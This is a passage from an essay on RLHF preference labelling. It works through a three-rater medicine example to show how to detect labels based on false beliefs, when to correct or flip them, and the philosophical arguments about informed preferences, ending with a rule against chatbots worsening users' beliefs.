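| Thinks better of a trial if it found 3 days instead of half a day? | Yes | No | Yes | Says yes |
| Trusts "more than your guess" over "less than your guess"? | No | No | Yes | No |
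| Days stated when paid for accuracy | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Chance of choosing the medicine if it saved half a day | 38% | 88% | 82% | 82% |
| Chance of choosing it if it saved no time | 27% | 27% | 73% | 73% |

Reversing the trial's result doesn't distinguish rater 1 from rater 3. Only the trust test separates rater 1 from a rater 3 who believes his own claim, and only payment exposes a rater 3 who is pretending. The trust test also needs payment to work on the pretender. If he gave 3 days as his guess and then answered honestly about the message, he would trust "less than your guess" because he privately believes it, whereas a motivated believer would do the opposite.

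Rater 2's answers show why a project shouldn't treat a strong preference as a sign of bias. She is the most likely of the three to choose the medicine at its true benefit, and she passes every test. At zero benefit, her chance of choosing it falls to 27%, since she wants it only for the time.

### When a rater accepts the correction and finds a new reason

Suppose rater 3 accepts the half-day figure but still chooses the medicine, now saying that it prevents complications. He may be changing his reason to protect his verdict, as some of the people in Rovelo and colleagues' immigration study may have done. If the evidence disproves the new reason too, and he offers a third, his verdict probably doesn't rest on any of them.

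People often have several reasons for a choice and give only the one that seems sufficient. Someone who believes a medicine will save 3 days has no need to mention complications, or to explain that he hates lying in bed. If he learns that it won't save 3 days, those other reasons start to matter. The form may also have asked only about recovery time.

The project can learn more by asking labellers for all their reasons before the correction, since nobody can invent a reason in response to evidence they haven't seen. It could also ask a comparison group who never see the correction whether complications affected their choice. If 10 in 100 of them say yes, compared with 35 in 100 of those who saw it, then the correction prompted about 25 of the 35 yes answers. But it may have reminded some of those 25 people of a concern they really had.

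A new reason can be both a rationalisation and a clue to a real value. "It prevents complications" may be an excuse, but rater 3 does want to do something rather than just wait, and that wish is worth 2 points to him. The project can check the claim about complications the same way as the claim about days. It should also ask what he would choose if the medicine saved no time and prevented no complications. If he says he would still take it, the project can ask why, and he may then give that wish as his reason.

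### What the tests cost, and what they show about one label

To estimate the costs, suppose a project tests one belief on 1,000 raters, paying them $20 an hour plus bonuses of up to 50 cents each. The trust test offers everyone a bonus, while the payment test offers bonuses to half the raters and compares them with the rest. The times are guesses, including the two minutes of instructions for the trust test.

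| Test | Extra time per rater | Wages | Largest possible bonuses | Needs a known right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed trial result | 1 minute | $333 | None | No |
| Trust in news about one's guess | 3 minutes | $1,000 | $500 | Yes |
| Payment for accuracy | 20 seconds | $111 | $250 | Yes |
| Verdict if the belief were false | 20 seconds | $111 | None | No |

At the same rate, wages for 10,000 ordinary labels that take two minutes each would be about $6,700. Running the trust test once is affordable, but running it for 20 beliefs could cost $30,000, so a project would have to save it for beliefs that affect many labels. The reversed trial is cheap but poor value, because honest raters can easily fail it.

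If raters' answers varied about as much as those of Thaler's participants, 1,000 raters would be enough to measure the average gap in trust to within about 3 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to detect a gap of 9 points. The test is far too imprecise for judging one person. Each of Thaler's participants judged about nine political messages, and his figures imply a margin of error of roughly 35 points for a gap calculated from one person's answers. Reducing that to 9 points would take well over 100 questions. So a project could learn that raters who want to act tend to overestimate medicines, but it couldn't use the test to decide that rater 3's label was motivated and rater 1's was honest.

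The supposition question is more useful for a single label because it is about one rater's choice between two particular responses. If he answers it accurately, the project can estimate his corrected label without knowing why he believed in the 3 days. The group tests help show how far to rely on such answers. If the tests reveal a general wish to act, the project should ask each rater about that wish instead of assuming that everyone has it.

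The political experiments may not be a good guide to how raters judge chatbot answers, and none of them used AI preference data. The nearest equivalent in AI labelling is the bonus scheme in *Bias in the Loop*, which was unsuccessful. However, a bonus for coming top of a group rewards effort without necessarily making it best to report each belief honestly. A project that wants to use any of the four tests on preference labels should first try it on a belief it has planted itself, for example by showing some raters a misleading advertisement. It would then know which of them had made an honest mistake.

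## What should happen to the label once its parts have been estimated?

Suppose a project team has asked raters 1, 2 and 3 what they believe, and good trials show that the medicine saves half a day. All three labels favour the medicine. The team now has to decide what to train the reward model on.

We can compare the project's options by how often the labels would favour the medicine. Suppose rater 3 sincerely believes the 3-day figure, so he chooses the medicine 98% of the time, while the other two choose it 88% of the time. If all three had the true figure and kept the same values, they would choose it 38%, 88% and 82% of the time. If the project has equal numbers of each kind of rater, the medicine now gets 91% of the labels but should get 69%.

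### Five ways to treat the labels

The project could calculate a corrected label for each rater, assuming it knows what the rater believed and everything else that affected the choice. This gives the correct label for rater 1, which is 38% for the medicine. It also gives the correct label for rater 2 if the project uses her own belief report, but if the project assumed that she expected 3 days like the others, it would calculate 38% for her too. For rater 3, the calculation leaves out the 2 points for doing something and gives 38% instead of 82%. The project can train on these percentages directly by counting rater 1's comparison as 0.38 of a vote for the medicine and 0.62 of a vote for waiting.

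The project could instead tell the raters the fact and ask them again. If they all accept the evidence, all three labels will be right, and the project never has to discover rater 3's wish to do something. If half of the people like raters 1 and 3 reject the evidence, 80% of the labels favor the medicine. Rater 2 already knew the fact, but she might take the note as a hint that she had chosen wrongly. The project also has to reach the raters, which it often can't do for an old dataset.

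A more cautious project might reduce the weight of labels that come with a false belief, for example by halving their effect on the loss. This makes sense if a doubtful label is mostly random error. But the halved labels, including rater 1's, all still favour the medicine, so its share falls only from 91.5% to 90.6%. Halving also reduces the influence of rater 3's real preference. If the project didn't ask about beliefs and halved every label that favoured the medicine, rater 2 would also lose half her influence.

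Keeping the labels unchanged assumes that false beliefs rarely decide the verdict, or that they cancel out. This is right for rater 2 and nearly right for rater 3, who would usually choose the medicine anyway, but it leaves rater 1's error in the data.

Finally, a pharmacologist could handle accuracy separately, as the ballistics experts did in Denver, so that the labels inform only the values. The existing labels combine a belief with a value, so the project would need new comparisons between described outcomes, such as 6.5 days of illness with side effects and 7 days without. Raters 1 and 2 would answer correctly. Rater 3 would choose the shorter illness only 38% of the time, because the description doesn't mention doing anything. The project could fix this by describing the actions as well, but only if it noticed the omission.

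| Treatment | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 38% | 88% | 82% | 69% |
| Calculate the label, overlooking rater 3's wish | 38% | 88% | 38% | 55% |
| Give the fact and ask again, all accept it | 38% | 88% | 82% | 69% |
| Give the fact and ask again, half of raters 1 and 3 reject it | 63% | 88% | 90% | 80% |
| Halve the weight of labels with a false belief | 88% | 88% | 98% | 91% |
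| Keep the labels | 88% | 88% | 98% | 91% |
| Separate check, comparing outcomes only | 38% | 88% | 38% | 55% |

Asking raters again is best where possible, even though some will resist. Otherwise, the choice between calculating labels and keeping them depends on the mix of raters. In this mixture, calculating labels brings the average closer to the right answer, but it would do worse with more raters like rater 3.

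### When to reverse a label

Some projects can't store a percentage. A test set may need one preferred response for each question, so the project has to either keep a label or flip it. Let us say that a verdict rests on a false belief if the rater would usually choose the other response once the belief was corrected and the values stayed the same. Rater 1's verdict does, and the other two raters' verdicts don't. If *q* is the probability that a verdict rests on the false belief, then

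expected cost of flipping = (1 − *q*) × cost of a wrong flip

expected cost of keeping = *q* × cost of a missed correction

Flipping has the lower expected cost when

*q* > cost of a wrong flip / (cost of a wrong flip + cost of a missed correction)

The threshold for flipping a label has the same form as the nurse's threshold for calling a remedy unsafe. It follows from the general rule in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Elkan points out that this can mean acting as if the less likely possibility were true. Suppose a wrong flip has a cost of 3 and a missed correction has a cost of 1. The threshold for *q*, the probability that the verdict rests on the false belief, is then 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. If *q* is 0.6, the verdict probably does rest on the false belief, but flipping it has an expected cost of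 1.2 and keeping it only 0.6.

In this example a wrong flip is weighted more heavily than a missed correction because it removes a real value and attributes to the rater a choice he would reject, while a missed correction leaves an error that another check may still catch. These weights are invented, and choosing them is a value judgment, so the project should set them before it sees which labels they would change. If it gave a missed correction a weight of 9, the threshold would fall to 0.25, and up to three quarters of its flips could be wrong. A project this worried about a dangerous answer would do better to block the answer directly than to reverse labels that raters gave honestly.

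#### Estimating *q*

If 38 raters chose the medicine and claimed that it saves 3 days, and 24 of them also want to do something, as in the earlier example, then only 14 of the verdicts rest on the false belief. For a rater picked at random from this group, *q* is 14/38, or 0.37, and the project should keep the label.

Asking the raters what they would choose if the medicine saved only half a day can change this. Suppose 90% of the 14 correctly say that they would usually wait, and 10% of the 24 wrongly say the same. About 15 people then give this answer and 12.6 of them are right, so *q* rises to 0.84 for anyone who gives it, and the project should flip the label. But if 20% of the 24 gave the wrong answer because they were embarrassed by their real reason, *q* would be only 0.72, just below the threshold. The project therefore needs some evidence about how well people predict their own choices.

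The belief also has to be false. If there were a 15% chance that the trials were wrong, a *q* of 0.84 would fall to about 0.71. This is one reason to correct only demonstrably false beliefs, where that chance is very small.

The same reasoning shows when to ask the rater again. Suppose asking adds a loss of 0.2 on the same scale and settles the question. The project should then keep the label if *q* is below 0.2, flip it if *q* is above about 0.93, and ask in between. Most doubtful labels fall in that range, so a project that can reach its raters should seldom flip a label without asking.

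### Why an informed preference might count for more

The threshold sets how sure a project should be, but it gives no reason to care what the rater would have chosen with better information. The economist John Harsanyi offers one in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. He describes a man with pneumonia who wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment, when B would do almost nothing and medicine A would work. The man's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for A. Harsanyi thinks ethics and welfare economics should go by informed preferences, which he had earlier called "true" preferences.

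His reason is that people want to get real results, not just to believe they have. He also separates facts from attitudes, much as the scoring formula does. Because the correct information is the same for everyone, he concludes that any remaining differences between people's informed preferences must come from their attitudes. This is why raters 1 and 2 should still disagree after a correction.

An informed preference may differ from what a doctor would recommend. Harsanyi mentions that Freud, during his last and very painful illness, refused strong painkillers because he wanted to think clearly. Anyone who assumed that every informed patient wanted relief would have "corrected" a choice that Freud made knowing what it would mean for him.

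Harsanyi suggests two ways to work out somebody's informed preference. One is to reason from the person's own preferences. If an option has important advantages by his own standards and no significant disadvantages, he would probably choose it if he knew about them. The other is to look at what knowledgeable people prefer and assume he would feel much the same unless something prevents him from enjoying the benefit. The second method is risky for labels because it could overwrite rater 2's values, just as an expert's answer would. Harsanyi says we have no rational grounds for defining someone's interests by our own values, so the project should use the second method only as a hint about what to ask.

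#### Advice from an informed self

The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a more careful version in 1986. He imagines giving a person complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, along with flawless practical reasoning (described in the 2007 blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*). We then ask this informed self what he would want his actual self to want, rather than what he wants for himself.

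The difference matters because knowledge can change what is useful to a person. Suppose one response recommends rest and explains why, and another only recommends rest. A fully informed rater might find the explanation a waste of time because he already knows it, but he would want his uninformed self to read it. Anyone who corrects a rater's belief about the medicine should likewise take into account that the chatbot's users won't know everything the trials found.

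Railton was trying to define what is good for a person. A corrected label is a smaller claim, since it estimates what a person would choose in one case if one of their beliefs were replaced. That narrower scope helps answer some of the objections to his theory.

### Objections to correcting the label

#### It is paternalistic

A project that changes rater 1's label replaces what he chose with an estimate of what he would have chosen. Harsanyi answers that an informed preference still relies on the person's own values. He also thinks that forcibly preventing people from harming themselves is justified only in extreme cases, while refusing to help them do it is usually allowed. For example, we don't have to buy an alcoholic another drink, even if we aren't allowed to forcibly stop them from drinking.

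By this standard, a developer may decline to train a chatbot on rater 1's label, since this doesn't stop the rater from taking the medicine. Flipping the label goes further, because it adds a choice he never made. The project doesn't misrepresent him if it presents the flipped label as an estimate, but it does if it reports that "raters preferred waiting".

#### The corrector may be wrong or partial

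Harsanyi admits that we can only define another person's informed preferences using the best information we have, which may contain errors. The person being corrected will usually think his actual preferences are already informed. Rater 1 would say his corrected label is the medicine, because he believes it saves 3 days. The disagreement is about evidence, so the project has to show him the trials instead of relying on its authority.

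A project can also bias its data even if every correction is accurate. Suppose 100 raters choose the medicine and 100 choose waiting, and 40 verdicts on each side would flip if a false belief were corrected. Correcting all 80 would leave the totals at 100 each. If the project checks only the people who chose the medicine, perhaps because its staff dislike overprescribing, the medicine's share falls from 50% to 30%. The project should therefore choose which labels to check without regard to the verdict.

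#### An informed person may have different values

The philosopher Connie Rosati argued that a fully informed adviser might not care about what the person being advised cares about. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self would need empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but if she lacks empathy, she may not care what that informed self wants. Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist, because nobody could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of insensitivity while keeping a personality that could choose between them.

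Norlin replies that these arguments apply to theories that require a person to know everything about her options, not to more modest ones that require only what she can know. Correcting one belief requires even less, since Rater 1 doesn't need new emotional capacities to understand that the medicine saves half a day. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* defends even full-information theories against Rosati, partly by counting a person's ideals among the things that motivate her.

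A single fact can change what a person seems to value. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot with no consciousness. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness in this way, though his concern for real animals could remain the same. De Font-Reaulx allows for such cases by dividing the value of something into its worth in itself and its worth for its expected effects. Correcting a belief about the effects should change only the second part.

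Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a harder case. A man's fully informed self goes through a religious conversion, which the facts permit but don't require, and now wants the man to convert too, though this would be unreasonable from the man's own point of view. Shemmer proposes that the informed self should give only advice that could in principle be justified to the actual person, at least through somebody the person has reason to trust. He argues that even this version of Railton's theory fails to match our ordinary idea of well-being, but the condition is useful for labels. The project can justify rater 1's correction to him by showing him the trials and reminding him how much time he said he would need to save, but it has nothing comparable to show rater 2 if it changes her label to "wait".

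### A rule against making beliefs worse

A project that decides not to correct a rater's belief should still avoid making it less accurate. Kanwal and Tran include a rule of this kind, which they call Epistemic Integrity, among their proposed limits on how AI systems may influence people. For every belief that influences a person's preferences, it requires that

expected error after the next step ≤ error now

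They suggest several ways to measure error, including the Brier score, the squared error subtracted from 1 in the quadratic score. Rater 1 thinks there is a 90% chance that the medicine saves more than a day on average. It doesn't, so his error is 0.9², or 0.81. If a chatbot's enthusiastic answer raised his estimate to 95%, his error would rise to about 0.90 and the chatbot would break the rule. An answer that lowered his estimate to 60% would reduce his error to 0.36.

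The rule applies to each belief separately, so the chatbot couldn't make up for one false belief by correcting another. If it told rater 1 the truth about recovery time but left him with an exaggerated fear of side effects, it would still break the rule.

Kanwal and Tran apply the rule only to factual error, not to moral disagreement. The chatbot must not leave rater 2 with a worse estimate of the days saved, but the rule gives it no reason to change how much she minds being ill. Kanwal and Tran also advise caution where reliable evidence is limited. A chatbot shouldn't treat a user's view of a doubtful herbal remedy as an error just because it differs from the latest estimate.

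The rule is a minimum standard. A system that leaves rater 1's false belief alone complies, although Kanwal and Tran say that a system may also help to reduce errors where the evidence is good. The rule also does not prevent manipulation by true statements. A chatbot could make someone's beliefs more accurate while frightening them into different priorities. Kanwal and Tran separately limit how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, compared with a chosen baseline. But learning the truth about the medicine would also shift rater 1's preference a long way at once. Whether the correction breaks that limit depends on the baseline, so a developer would need one that allows for people learning relevant facts.

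For a labelling project, the rule matters most after training. If a reward model learns from uncorrected labels that people like to hear about a three-day benefit, the chatbot may convince users who didn't already believe in that benefit. The project could keep rater 1's label as a record of his choice and still test whether users' beliefs become less accurate after they talk to the chatbot.

### A record that others can check

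Anyone reviewing a correction needs to see what the project started with and why it made the change. The project should therefore keep the original label and store the correction beside it. For rater 1, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Rater 1's record | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Original label | Medicine preferred to waiting | Whether the project still has the rater's own choice |
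| Belief report | "3 days"; 90% sure that it saves more than one day | Whether the question suggested an answer |
| Evidence | Several trials, 0.2 to 0.8 days, with the date and the name of whoever assessed them | Whether the trials contradict what he meant |
| Corrected label | 38% for the medicine, using 1 point a day and a penalty of 1 for side effects | The calculation, and *q* and the two costs if the project flipped the label |
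| Response to the correction | After reading the trials, gives a 40% chance of choosing the medicine | Whether he answered before seeing the project's estimate |

With this record, the project can reverse or update a correction, which it couldn't do if it had stored only "wait". If later trials found that the medicine saved 2 days for patients like these, rater 1's score would become 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, and his corrected label would rise to 73%.

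The last entry needs care because people often fail to notice when somebody switches a choice they have made, an effect called choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not detect swapped preferences in RLHF labelling. Asking "We changed your answer to waiting, is that right?" would therefore be a poor test, because their approval may mean very little. The project should instead show them the evidence and both responses, ask for a fresh judgment, and only then reveal the corrected label. *Aligning to Illusions* also found that reward models absorbed the resulting instability in the labels without any visible change in the standard performance measures, so a project can't assume that those measures will reveal bad corrections.

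Asking every rater would be too expensive, so the project could ask about a random sample of the labels it flipped. With a threshold of 0.75, flipping is worthwhile on average only if no more than 25% of the flips are wrong. The project can count a flip as wrong if the rater accepts the evidence and still gives the original response more than a 50% chance. If 20 flips out of 100 are wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 28%, so the true rate might be above 25%. With 80 out of 400, the interval runs from about 16% to 24%.

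The project should also look at who rejects the corrections. If 20% of 400 raters reject them, that could be 10% of one group of 350 and 90% of another group of 50. If those 50 people all lose pay when they stay home, the project has probably been overwriting their values, and it should restore their original labels.
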